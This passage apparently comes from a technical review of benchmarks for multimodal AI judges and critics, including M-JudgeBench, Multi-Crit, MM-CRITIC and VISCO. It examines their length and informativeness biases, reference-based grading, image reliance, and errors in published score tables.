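Some of the categories also have little to do with critique. A typical bias item asks whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the right answer is always "unclear", so a critic that prefers cautious answers would get a perfect score. The small model Llama-3.2-11B scored 21 percent, so it must usually have preferred the definite answer. The 1,200 visual question-answering pairs each contain a known correct answer and a made-up wrong one, which makes them two-option quiz questions. The top models scored 86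 or 87 percent on these. The items closest to real critique pair a correct long answer with one that contains a major error, and on those the same models scored about 63 percent.

R1-Reward, a specialised judge model, later scored 80.1 percent with the safety items left out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score without those items works out at about 73 percent, so the improvement is about seven points. But a strong result on one of these benchmarks is poor evidence of a strong result on another. R1-Reward scored 44.5 percent on M-JudgeBench, which is worse than a coin toss. UnifiedReward-7B, which reached 81.6 percent on VL-RewardBench after extra training, scored 63.5 percent on Multimodal RewardBench and 51.2 percent on M-JudgeBench.

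### Long answers against short ones

M-JudgeBench has 3,712 pairs of answers, built from seven existing visual reasoning benchmarks. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, generated answers at several levels of randomness, and GPT-4.1 then extracted and checked the final answers. Of the pairs, 1,364 compare reasoning of similar length, 1,610 test for length bias, and 738 contain flawed reasoning that still reaches the right answer.

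The length test includes two equally large sets that pair a short chain of reasoning with a long one. The short chain is correct in one set, and the long chain is correct in the other. A critic that ignores length should do about equally well on both. The average of the two percentage scores measures how well the critic recognises the correct answer, and the difference between them indicates its length bias.

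| Critic | Short chain is correct | Long chain is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2 | 74.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 47.4 | 72.0 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9 | 40.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 52.6 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5 | 79.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have almost the same average score, but GPT-4.1 is strongly biased toward the longer answer, while Qwen3-VL-4B is biased toward the shorter one. A benchmark in which the better answer was usually longer would rank GPT-4.1 far above Qwen, even though Qwen does slightly better when length doesn't indicate which answer is better.

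The remaining length pairs, about a quarter of the whole benchmark, are more extreme. They set a bare correct answer, such as "Final Answer: X", against a full chain of reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer 23 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 only 4 percent. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so both models clearly favoured the answer with reasoning.

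Length bias may be only part of the reason for that preference. These pairs come from questions that all the answering models had failed, including Gemini and GPT-4.1. As critics, these two may have worked through the problem, repeated their earlier mistake and agreed with the wrong answer. The pairs also lower the overall scores, and with them included, 12 of the 20 models tested score below chance. Without them, Gemini would score about 79 percent instead of 65, and GPT-4.1 about 66 percent instead of 50.

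The larger models did much better on the flawed-reasoning pairs. Gemini scored between 92 and 99 percent, depending on the type of flaw. The builders had planted these flaws in answers to fairly easy questions, so the high scores fit the evidence that planted errors are easier to find than natural ones.

### When the better answer depends on the criterion

A short, accurate description of a picture may be better on factual accuracy, while a richer one with an invented detail is better on completeness. A single label for the better answer overall can't record both judgments. Xiong and colleagues built Multi-Crit to test whether a judge can give different verdicts on the same pair when asked about different criteria.

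Open-ended answers can be judged on five criteria: completeness, visual detail, factual accuracy, expressiveness and clarity. Reasoning answers have five of their own, including logic and efficiency. The builders kept pairs whose answers were similar in length. For reasoning, they used only pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, so that correctness alone could not determine which was better. They also discarded every pair on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all agreed. Nine doctoral students then spent 289 hours labelling the pairs one criterion at a time. The final set has 425 pairs and 1,425 judgments, and in 315 of the pairs at least two criteria favour different answers.

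The main measure, *pluralistic accuracy*, is the share of pairs on which a judge is right about every criterion. The best result, from o4-mini, was 32.8 percent on open-ended pairs and 53.2 percent on reasoning pairs. The low open-ended score mostly reflects ordinary errors on individual criteria adding up. An open-ended pair has 3.3 labelled criteria on average, and o4-mini was right about 70 percent of individual criteria. If its mistakes were independent, it would get every criterion right on about 0.70^3.3, or 31 percent, of pairs, which is close to the actual result.

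The *conflict matching rate* is a more revealing measure. It is how often a judge gets both criteria right when two criteria favour different answers. Random guessing would score 25 percent, and a judge that always picks the same winner would score zero. On open-ended answers, GPT-4o scored 44.9 percent, the highest of any model, while the specialised judge UnifiedReward-7B scored 8.4 percent. In five out of six pairs with a conflict, UnifiedReward picked the same answer on all the conflicting criteria. It seems to apply one overall preference to every criterion. Separate marks from such a judge for accuracy, completeness and clarity will be much the same.

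Small samples also limit these rankings. The six best models on open-ended pairs have pluralistic accuracies between 29.8 and 32.8 percent. With 299 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about five points.

### What training a judge adds

Developers have tried to improve judges by training them on examples of good judgments. LLaVA-Critic is a version of the open model LLaVA-OneVision trained on 113,000 examples, about 73,000 of them scores and 40,000 comparisons. GPT-4o supplied the scores and wrote the explanations for both kinds. LLaVA-Critic is a free substitute for GPT-4o as a judge, but it learns GPT-4o's mistakes along with its skills, so agreement between the two shows that the imitation worked without showing that the judgments are right.

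The gains do not reliably carry over to new instructions. On Multi-Crit's open-ended pairs, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-Critic judged 46 percent of individual criteria correctly, compared with 51 percent for the model it was trained from. Three judges based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on one criterion, whether an answer is grounded in the picture, but did not consistently improve at handling conflicts between criteria. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to training on overall preferences, which does not teach a judge that the better answer can depend on the criterion.

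Training data can also be designed to counter a known bias. The M-JudgeBench team trained judges called M-Judger on pairs of solutions generated by *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that builds many solutions step by step and explores promising branches further. The search produces correct and incorrect solutions, both short and long. The correct answer is shorter in some pairs and longer in others, so a judge cannot learn to rely on length.

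The table shows the effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent:

| Training | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | M-JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 65.7 | 50.8 |
| 142,000 existing preference pairs | 77.2 | 65.4 | 53.5 |
| The same, plus 13,000 search-generated pairs | 76.8 | 65.7 | 57.5 |
| Existing pairs, then reinforcement learning on a mixture | 80.8 | 65.5 | 62.4 |

Existing preference data accounts for most of the gain on VL-RewardBench, and no version raised its score on Multimodal RewardBench. The search-generated pairs helped mainly on M-JudgeBench, which tests the same skill. About nine-tenths of the improvement there between the second and last rows came from the length-bias pairs, but the final model still got only 44.5 percent of those pairs right. The training reduced length bias, but the results give little evidence that it improved judgment in general.

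How a judge is trained also matters. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-30B to judge single images, for example on whether an image was safe or matched its description. One version learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates correct outputs. Another learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which it wrote out its reasoning and a verdict, and received a reward for a correct verdict in the right format.

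Both versions did well on the kind of task they were trained on. The team then asked them to choose the safer of two images, a format neither had seen in training. The untrained model had an F1 score of 73 on this task, compared with 49 for the supervised version and 82 for the version trained by reinforcement learning. The supervised judge had apparently learned the format of its training tasks more than how to judge safety. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because only that version learned to reason before its verdict. Judging images also differs from judging written answers. Still, the result suggests that a judge trained to give scores may do poorly when used to compare.

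### Why scores and choices contradict each other

A judge may give answer A a higher score than answer B, then pick B when comparing the two directly. Yang and colleagues used about 1,000 items to measure how often a model's separate scores agreed with its direct choices. Agreement ranged from 46 to 61 percent across the eight existing models they tested.

A judge's scores can contradict its direct comparisons partly because the scores are coarse. It may give two answers a 4 each but still pick a winner when it compares them. Position bias can cause contradictions too, since it can affect a comparison but not the score of an answer shown alone. Scores and choices also vary from run to run, so some contradictions would appear even if the judge used the same standard each time.

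Seeing two answers together can also change what the judge pays attention to. In one example from LLaVA-Critic's training data, the judge scores a caption for a picture of a toy-sized train in a park. The caption mentions four red cars, and the judge gives it 85 out of 100, faulting it for leaving out a building and a fence. When the judge compares the same caption with one that mentions six cars, it decides by the number of cars and doesn't mention the missing building. Comparing two answers draws attention to their differences, which makes it easy to overlook mistakes they share.

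Yang and colleagues trained their judge, FairJudge, partly by rewarding it when its scores and choices led to the same conclusion. Agreement between the two rose from 60.6 percent in the starting model to 65.5 percent. A judge could be perfectly consistent and still wrong, so accuracy has to be checked separately. On a text-only test with human labels, FairJudge's agreement with people also rose, from 70 to 77 percent.

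These contradictions affect MM-CRITIC directly, because its labels come from scoring each answer separately, while its critics choose between two answers. GPT-4o both assigned the scores and served as a critic. When it compared medium- and high-quality answers as a critic, it contradicted its own earlier ratings in 41 percent of pairs. Much of the disagreement probably arose because it saw the reference answer only when rating, but the change from scoring to choosing may have contributed. A benchmark builder could separate the two causes by having the annotating model compare each pair directly, with the reference answer and with the answers shown in both orders, and keeping only the pairs where its choices match its ratings.

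## Grading written critiques against references and rubrics

MM-CRITIC and VISCO both use an OpenAI model to grade written critiques. In MM-CRITIC, the grader compares each critique with another model's critique and gives it a mark out of 10. In VISCO, the grader only checks whether a critique identifies an error that people have already described.

### How MM-CRITIC produces a critique score

GPT-4o writes a reference critique of each answer, using the human-written reference answer and the rubric. It is instructed to give specific, point-by-point feedback and suggest improvements. Zeng and colleagues give every reference critique a fixed score of 8 out of 10. GPT-4.1 then scores each critic's critique relative to the reference critique, using whole numbers from 0 to 10.

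The *critique score* is the average of these marks:

critique score = (1/*N*) Σ *s*(*cᵢ*, *rᵢ*),

where *N* is the number of answers, *cᵢ* is the critic's critique of answer *i*, *rᵢ* is the reference critique of the same answer, and *s* is the grader's mark.

Zeng and colleagues write that the score of 8 represents "human levels", but people supplied only the reference answers, and GPT-4o wrote the critiques. According to the rubric's caption, human experts check and annotate, but according to the description of the procedure, GPT-4o does this work. The same anchor of 8 was better justified in CriticEval, where human experts revised the reference critiques.

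A score above 8 in MM-CRITIC therefore means that GPT-4.1 rated a critic's work above GPT-4o's. It doesn't show that the critic did better than a person. GPT-4o also scored 7.50 as a critic without the reference answer or the rubric, so having both, along with fuller instructions, added about half a point. Similarly, in CriticEval, GPT-4-turbo drafted the reference critiques and scored 7.84 for its own critiques of single answers, while the next-best model that Lan and colleagues list scored 6.03.

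The rest of the scale is poorly defined. The grader's prompt allows a mark above 8 if the critique is better than the reference, but does not define a 7 or a 4. The scale also has much less room above the anchor than below it. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest average score, 8.51. Since the maximum is 10, GPT-4.1 must have placed at least a quarter of Gemini's critiques above GPT-4o's. If it gave most of the better critiques a 9, as it did in three published examples, the share would be more than half.

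The critique score shows differences between critics that critique accuracy does not. GPT-4o mini judged almost as many answers correctly as GPT-4o, but its critiques scored 6.58, compared with 7.50 for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was more accurate than either Llama 4 model, yet it had the lowest critique score of all 18 critics, 4.77. These critics may often reach the right verdict without explaining it well. They may also write shorter critiques, which GPT-4.1 seems to penalise.

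### What the rubric covers

The rubric's common criteria concern whether an answer is correct and well written. Zeng and colleagues add criteria for each type of task:

| Task type | Additional criteria |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | True and relevant to the question |
| Perception | Enough correct detail, with lower ratings for very brief answers |
| Information extraction | Extracts information that answers the question |
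| Planning | Feasible in the real world |
| Science | Consistent with scientific facts |
| Mathematics | Sound reasoning and a correct result |
| Coding | Uses only real features of the language, with a sound framework and correct output |
| Metric | Named "effective utilization", but described in the same words as the science criterion |

The last row looks like a copying mistake, which would leave GPT-4o with no useful guidance for that type.

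A larger problem is that all the criteria describe a good answer rather than a good critique. They help GPT-4o rate the answers, but none covers whether a critique found the most serious error or reported errors that the answer doesn't contain. Only GPT-4o's instructions describe a good critique, and neither the critics nor GPT-4.1 receives that description. The critics are told only to write a "comprehensive" critique, so a critic that explains an error perfectly but suggests no improvement could lose marks for omitting something that only GPT-4o was told to include.

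### Why graders need a correct reference

Early evidence that a reference helps a model judge comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare two models' answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 judgments. Failures fell to 6 when GPT-4 had to solve the problem itself before judging, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate request and the researchers put that solution in the judging prompt as a reference.

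GPT-4 had written the reference itself, so the reference added no outside knowledge. It helped because GPT-4 had solved the problem before seeing the other models' answers. When GPT-4 could see those answers, it failed even some elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately, often by repeating a mistake from the answers. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance.

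A judge's own answer is a useful reference only if it is right. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the 40 references GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 had the wrong answer or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

The researchers corrected these references and added 160 questions in business and finance. Financial professionals wrote the new questions and answers, spending about an hour on each pair. Six models then answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the 1,200 responses. The researchers dropped the 14 percent of cases where the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then acted as judges, with either no reference, their own answer as the reference, or a human-written one.

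The table shows how well four of the judges agreed with the experts on which of two responses was correct. The figures are Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Did the judge answer the question correctly? | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
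| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a human reference, the judges were reliable mainly on questions they could answer themselves. This is a serious limitation for benchmarks of hard tasks, where the judge is most likely to be wrong. Giving the judges a human-written answer restored most of the agreement. It also did so when they graded single responses, a task closer to GPT-4.1's in MM-CRITIC. On questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, GPT-4o's kappa as a judge was 0.16 without a reference and 0.81 with a human one.

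Krumdick and colleagues also tested what makes a reference useful, using the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, agreement with the experts was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, 0.61 with a GPT-4o reference that people had checked, and 0.69 with a human-written reference. The margins of error for the last two overlap, so a reference's correctness seems to matter much more than who wrote it.

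With a subtly wrong reference, it fell to 0.21. The researchers had kept the style of good references but added a false statement or faulty reasoning that changed the result, and the judges then rejected many correct responses. A wrong reference can therefore be worse than none. Builders on a limited budget can have people check model-written references instead of writing them from scratch. Even then, references written by the judge itself carry an extra risk, because judges were more lenient towards their own responses, especially when they had also written the reference or had none.

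### When judges ignore the reference

Judges don't always grade by the reference they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones and told judges to grade against them. Each judge graded answers that matched the original reference and answers that matched the false one. A judge that followed instructions would grade equally accurately with either reference.

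On a set of science questions called SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 percent with the original references to 49.8 percent with random replacements of the same kind. A judge could score 50 percent by rejecting every answer. Most of the judges' errors were rejections of answers that agreed with the false reference. When the replacement was plausible, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only to 77.1 percent. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement matched the answer the judge would have given, which suggests that the judges could do the task but relied more on their own knowledge than on the reference.

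Larger models were not consistently better, and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Training to reason probably helped. Qwen3-30B fell to 49.3 percent on the same test, while its reasoning version fell only to 85.2 percent. GPT-5 barely changed, from 97.6 to 95.3 percent. Builders who grade with a recent reasoning model should therefore have much less trouble with this than those who used GPT-4o.

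The two studies seem to contradict each other, since wrong references misled the judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study but had too little influence in Lee and colleagues'. The judges' confidence may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues used short facts that the judges knew well, with replacements that were often absurd. Krumdick and colleagues used long answers to hard questions, with errors that were easy to miss, although even there a judge sometimes noticed that a reference was wrong and overruled it. If so, graders will tend to overrule obviously wrong references and follow subtly wrong ones, and benchmark builders should spend their checking time on the hardest items.

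References also help when a judge supplies the training signal. *References Improve LLM Alignment* (2026) trained two small models on judgments of their own answers. The models scored about 5 points higher on AlpacaEval and 4 points higher on Arena-Hard when the judges used in training had references than when they did not. Model judges also score those two benchmarks, so the gains show that other judges preferred the answers, which is weaker evidence of improvement than a gain in correctness would be.

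All these studies used text and gave the judge a reference answer. MM-CRITIC instead gives its grader, GPT-4.1, a reference critique. This can serve the same purpose if the critique contains the right answer, as GPT-4o's critique of the Red Bull answer does by naming Ferrari and Italy. But GPT-4.1 cannot check whether GPT-4o reported the human answer correctly.

### The evidence that MM-CRITIC's scores are reliable

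Zeng and colleagues write that their experiments validate the critique scores. Their evidence consists of individual cases, a test that used other models as annotator and grader, and the weak argument that scores rise with model size.

In one of the cases, o4-mini correctly explains a mistake in a visual mathematics problem, and GPT-4.1 compares its critique with the reference and gives it a 9. The mark seems reasonable, but a few chosen examples can't show how often the grader is right. To measure that, people would need to mark a random sample of critiques without seeing the grader's marks.

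For the other test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote new reference critiques. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 then each graded five critics against them:

| Critic | References by GPT-4o, graded by GPT-4.1 | References by Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded by GPT-4.1 | References by Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.51 | 8.59 | 7.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.10 | 8.30 | 7.38 |
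| o4-mini | 7.93 | 8.26 | 7.44 |
| GPT-4o | 7.50 | 8.04 | 6.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.58 | 6.98 | 5.77 |

The ranking stays the same except in the last column, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini swap places and are 0.06 apart. Claude Sonnet 4 also shows no sign of favouring the other Claude model. This is fairly good evidence that the order of these five critics doesn't depend on a preference specific to GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o.

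The absolute scores are much less stable. GPT-4o scores 7.50, 8.04 or 6.72, depending on the source of the references and the grader. Four of the five critics score above the supposed human level of 8 in the middle column, but none do in the last. A claim that a model's critiques reach or exceed human level would therefore depend on the choice of grader.

Some of the change in scores could come from differences in the answers. The first column covers the full set of 4,471, but the decimals in the others are consistent with only about 230 and 214 answers. About half of these respond to open-ended questions, compared with 13 percent of the full set. Reweighting the original results to match that mix would raise GPT-4o's score only from 7.50 to 7.59, so the mix explains little of the rise to 8.04. The particular answers sampled may explain more. The drop from 8.04 to 6.72 is easier to interpret.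 The references came from the same model and the answers were nearly the same, so most of the drop must come from Claude Sonnet 4's stricter marking.

The critics in the test are also fairly easy to rank, since nearly two points separate the best from the worst. But in the main results, Grok 2 Vision, Pixtral Large and GPT-4o are within 0.1 points of each other, and nobody has tested whether a different grader would rank them in the same order. The test cannot reveal a bias that all the graders share, such as a preference for long critiques.

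Zeng and colleagues do not report how well the grader agrees with people. Lan and colleagues tested this kind of agreement in CriticEval by having three experts score critiques, then asking models to score the same critiques with the human-revised references in view. GPT-4-turbo's scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the experts', where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. GPT-3.5-turbo reached only 0.29, and one open model, InternLM2-20B, reached 0.04. Removing the references made GPT-4's agreement with people clearly worse.

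These results support the general method and show how much the choice of grader matters. They can't show that MM-CRITIC is reliable, because it uses a different grader, includes images, and relies on reference critiques that nobody revised.

In CriticEval, good answers were harder to critique well than poor ones, whereas in MM-CRITIC, critiques of high-quality answers received the highest scores. This may be because MM-CRITIC's high-quality group includes fully correct answers, for which a critic may need to do little more than agree. But CriticEval also includes correct answers, so the difference may come from the benchmarks' tasks, graders or references.

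### Do longer critiques get higher marks?

The clearest reason for caution about the critique scores is the gap between two sizes of the same model. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores 8.22, the second highest of all, while the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 6.91, although their critique accuracy is almost the same. On open-ended questions, the 32B model even scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the smaller Qwen model's longer critiques. Across the critics, scores tend to rise with average critique length, and no critic averaging below 1,000 on their measure of text length scores above 8. In the Red Bull case, GPT-4.1 praised the "more granular stepwise reasoning" in Qwen's critique. This may be related to judges' wider tendency to favour whatever is more informative.

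A correlation between length and score can't show how much of the effect is bias, because longer critiques may deserve higher marks for finding more errors and explaining them better. To separate the two, a benchmark builder would have to change a critique's length while keeping its content the same. Zheng and colleagues did this with 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of the list to each answer, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each judged the padded version better in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. The same test would be easy to run on MM-CRITIC's critiques with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

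The reference critiques may also affect length bias. Lan and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4 gave longer critiques higher marks in CriticEval, and they attribute this to the short, precise references that human experts had revised. This is plausible because a grader given a concise example of a good critique may be less likely to reward padding. But no one has compared concise and wordy references using the same grader and critiques.

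Until someone does, the 1.3-point gap between the Qwen models shouldn't count as evidence that the smaller one is a better critic. A benchmark builder could at least report the average length of each model's critiques next to its score and give all the critics the same word limit in their prompt.

### When the critique and the reference contradict each other

In MM-CRITIC's Python debugging case, the grader has a reference critique but no reference answer. Given a programmer's question about some code, the task is to say whether the code runs correctly and which line first leads to a "syntax or format error".

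GPT-4o's reference critique and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's critique both reject the answering model's reply, but for incompatible reasons. The reference critique places the fault in line 4, while Claude's states that the code runs.

GPT-4.1 gave Claude's critique a 9 and accepted in its explanation that the code works, which means the reference critique is wrong on the main point. Yet it also wrote that "both critiques broadly cover the necessary points" and never mentioned the contradiction. It then suggested that Claude should have said the programmer was asking about the output format, which Claude's critique had done.

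Zeng and colleagues present the case as a success, in which the grader gave the higher mark to the better critique, written by a strong coding model. Whether they are right depends on the reference answer, which they don't print. If that answer is "No, line 4", because the wrong format counts as an error, then Claude's critique contradicts it on both points and 9 is too high. If the answer is that the code runs, Claude deserves a high mark, but the anchor score of 8 for GPT-4o's critique is too high because that critique contains a central mistake.

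Without the reference answer, GPT-4.1 had to determine on its own whether the code runs, and Krumdick and colleagues found that judges are unreliable on questions they can't answer. Adding the reference answer to the grader's prompt would take little effort, since every item already has one. The prompt could also instruct the grader to check whether the two critiques disagree on a matter of fact before giving a mark, and a person could review the items where they do.

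The explanations in the published cases don't show a stable standard either. In the Red Bull case, GPT-4.1 preferred the critic's work partly because it was more detailed, and in the debugging case partly because it was "more focused and concise". Both critiques received a 9. Each reason is sensible for its case, but readers can't tell from them what an extra point means.

### Errors in the published scores

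MM-CRITIC's detailed results contain several values that can't be critique scores. For single-image closed questions, Pixtral-12B appears to score between 0.4 and 0.9 out of 10 on every type of task. These values are identical to its critique accuracies on the same questions, so someone probably pasted the wrong row. The same duplication appears for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on open-ended questions and for GPT-4o mini on single-image open-ended questions.

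The results contain other slips. On single-image closed questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's row is an exact copy of Llama-3.2-11B's. On the largest subset, o4-mini has a coding score of 80.84 on a scale with a maximum of 10.

The errors seem to be limited to the breakdown by task type. The main results give plausible scores for the three models with misplaced accuracies, such as 5.29 for Pixtral-12B on single-image closed questions. Averaging those subset scores, weighted by subset size, reproduces the overall scores. Readers can use the overall figures, but any comparison of task types needs checking against the accuracy results.

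### Matching explanations in VISCO

For VISCO, Wu and colleagues had three annotators each write a short explanation for every faulty reasoning step. If a critic calls one of these steps wrong, GPT-4o compares the critic's explanation with each human one separately and returns "correct" or "incorrect", which leaves no scale to calibrate. VISCO averages the three results, so a critic whose explanation matches two of the three gets two-thirds of the credit for that step.

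GPT-4o is instructed to focus on whether the explanation identifies the core mistake. Small omissions are acceptable, but the explanation must not add factual or logical errors. In the example where a model placed a graph's centre of symmetry at (2, 0), an explanation that puts the centre at (0, 0) would match. An explanation that says the graph has no symmetry would not match, even though it correctly calls the step wrong.

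This kind of grading makes the problems in MM-CRITIC much less likely. Once a critique has identified the error, extra length can't raise its score, and each extra claim could add a mistake. People write the explanations used as the standard, and using three reduces the effect of one annotator's wording or oversight. In the debugging case, a person would have had to explain what was wrong with the reply, and a critique that contradicted that explanation would have failed instead of receiving a 9.

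Wu and colleagues also checked the grader by comparing 100 of the critics' explanations with the human ones by hand. Their verdicts matched GPT-4o's in 80 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.61, which they call high agreement. With 100 cases, the true rate could be roughly eight points higher or lower. Small differences in explanation F1 between critics may therefore come from the grader, particularly if its mistakes favour some styles of writing. GPT-4o was also the best critic in VISCO, and they used no second grader to test whether it favoured its own explanations.

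In a separate check, annotators picked the better critique in pairs covering 200 items. VISCore's correlation with their choices was 0.58. A version using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean reached 0.42. BLEU, an older measure that counts shared words and phrases, reached 0.41 when applied to the explanations. A model that compares meanings grades critiques better than a count of matching words, but it is still far from reproducing human preferences.

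This method takes a lot of human labour, since three explanations for each of VISCO's 1,346 faulty steps come to about 4,000. The grading also covers only whether a critic explained a known error. A critic gets no credit for a clear suggestion or for finding a real mistake that the annotators missed, and its comments on correct steps aren't graded. MM-CRITIC's comparison can in principle reward all of these, and it works for open-ended answers that don't divide neatly into right and wrong steps.

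A benchmark builder could combine the two methods by giving the grader a short list of the errors in each answer. A model could draft the list from the reference answer, and people would check it. The grader would first decide which of those errors the critique explains and whether the critique makes any false claims. It would score clarity and usefulness separately, so that good writing could not make up for a missed error.

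## How text draws a judge away from the image

A judge that receives the picture may still base its decision mostly on the text. Two studies from 2026 measure this. Zou and colleagues hid the picture and checked which pairs of answers the judges got wrong. Cai and colleagues kept the picture and the answer fixed and changed only the accompanying explanation. Neither study gave its judges a human-written reference answer, so the results apply most directly to critics, which also work without one.

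### Judging with and without the picture

The *image reliance score* is a judge's accuracy with the picture minus its accuracy without it, in percentage points. Zou and colleagues calculated it on two benchmarks of answer pairs, MLLM-as-a-Judge and VL-RewardBench.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with picture | Without picture | Image reliance | Image reliance on VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
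| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 | 53.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 | 2.5 |

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o made about 77 more correct choices in 7,756 pairs with the picture than without it. Zou and colleagues conclude that judges are "nearly blind to images", but a small net gain doesn't show that. The picture could change a judge's choice on hundreds of pairs and still produce a net gain near zero, if about as many choices became wrong as became right. The gain also depends on the benchmark. If the wording of the answers already indicates which one people preferred, the picture can add little.

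*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) shows how a related measure can mislead. One test edits the picture so that a true claim becomes false, or the reverse, and measures how far the judge's verdicts follow. Another plants a visual error and leaves the picture unedited. A judge that ignores the picture should catch no more than half of these errors. The judges beat that rate in 27 of the 36 cases, so most of them were using the picture. Yet in six of those 27 cases, the score on the editing test was low enough that an auditor could have concluded the judge ignored the picture. Most judges still made incomplete use of it, and the typical judge acted on only 54 percent of the edits that it could otherwise read.

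### When the more informative answer is wrong

To find out what the judges relied on, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the more *informative* answer in each pair, meaning the one that added more explanations, facts or context beyond a minimal reply. They gave it the question and both answers but not the image. On 100 pairs from each benchmark, its choices matched those of human annotators 91 and 94 percent of the time.

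They then split the pairs by whether people had preferred the more informative answer. *Informativeness bias* is the judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer, minus its accuracy when people preferred the less informative one. A judge without this bias would be equally accurate on both groups and score zero.

GPT-4o's overall accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge is 66.5 percent and its bias is 59 points. The more informative answer is the worse one in 32 percent of the pairs. If *x* is its accuracy on the other 68 percent and *y* its accuracy on these misleading pairs, then

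0.68*x* + 0.32*y* = 66.5 and *x* − *y* = 59.

Substituting *x* − 59 for *y* gives *x* = 66.5 + 0.32 × 59, or about 85 percent, so *y* is about 26 percent. On data with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, GPT-4o's accuracy would be (85 + 26)/2, or about 56 percent, only slightly better than chance.

A total of 66.5 percent means little on this benchmark, because a rule that always picked the more informative answer, without looking at the picture, would score 68 percent. None of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested reached that score with ordinary prompting. GPT-4o chose the more informative answer in about 82 percent of pairs, while people chose it in 68 percent.

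Part of this bias may come from reasonable guessing. When a judge cannot tell which answer is correct, the more informative one is the best guess on a benchmark where people prefer it two times in three. Guessing would not explain cases like the park bench, where the judge answered the question correctly when asked directly. Zou and colleagues present several such cases but do not count them.

Their split also assumes that people who preferred the less informative answer did so because it was more accurate, but some may simply have liked a shorter reply. Human annotators have zero bias only because their choices are the labels. Before running the tests, Zou and colleagues corrected labels they considered mistaken, and in some of the originals people seem to have made the same error as the models. In one, annotators had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags to one that said there were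 too many to count, although the picture shows far more than 27.

The split helps explain the low image reliance scores. The picture improved accuracy more on the misleading pairs than on the others, and hiding it increased the bias by up to 18.6 points. If the picture raised accuracy by 8 points on the misleading pairs, which make up 32% of the total, and lowered it by 2.3 points on the rest, the overall gain would be only about one point (0.32 × 8 − 0.68 × 2.3). A benchmark builder who wants to know whether a judge uses the picture should therefore report image reliance separately for the two groups.

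### Separating informativeness from length

More informative answers tend to be longer, so the bias could actually be a preference for length. Zou and colleagues measured length bias in the same way, as accuracy when the longer answer is better minus accuracy when the shorter one is. The table gives results on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

| Judge | Accuracy, more informative answer better | Accuracy, less informative answer better | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
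|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 |

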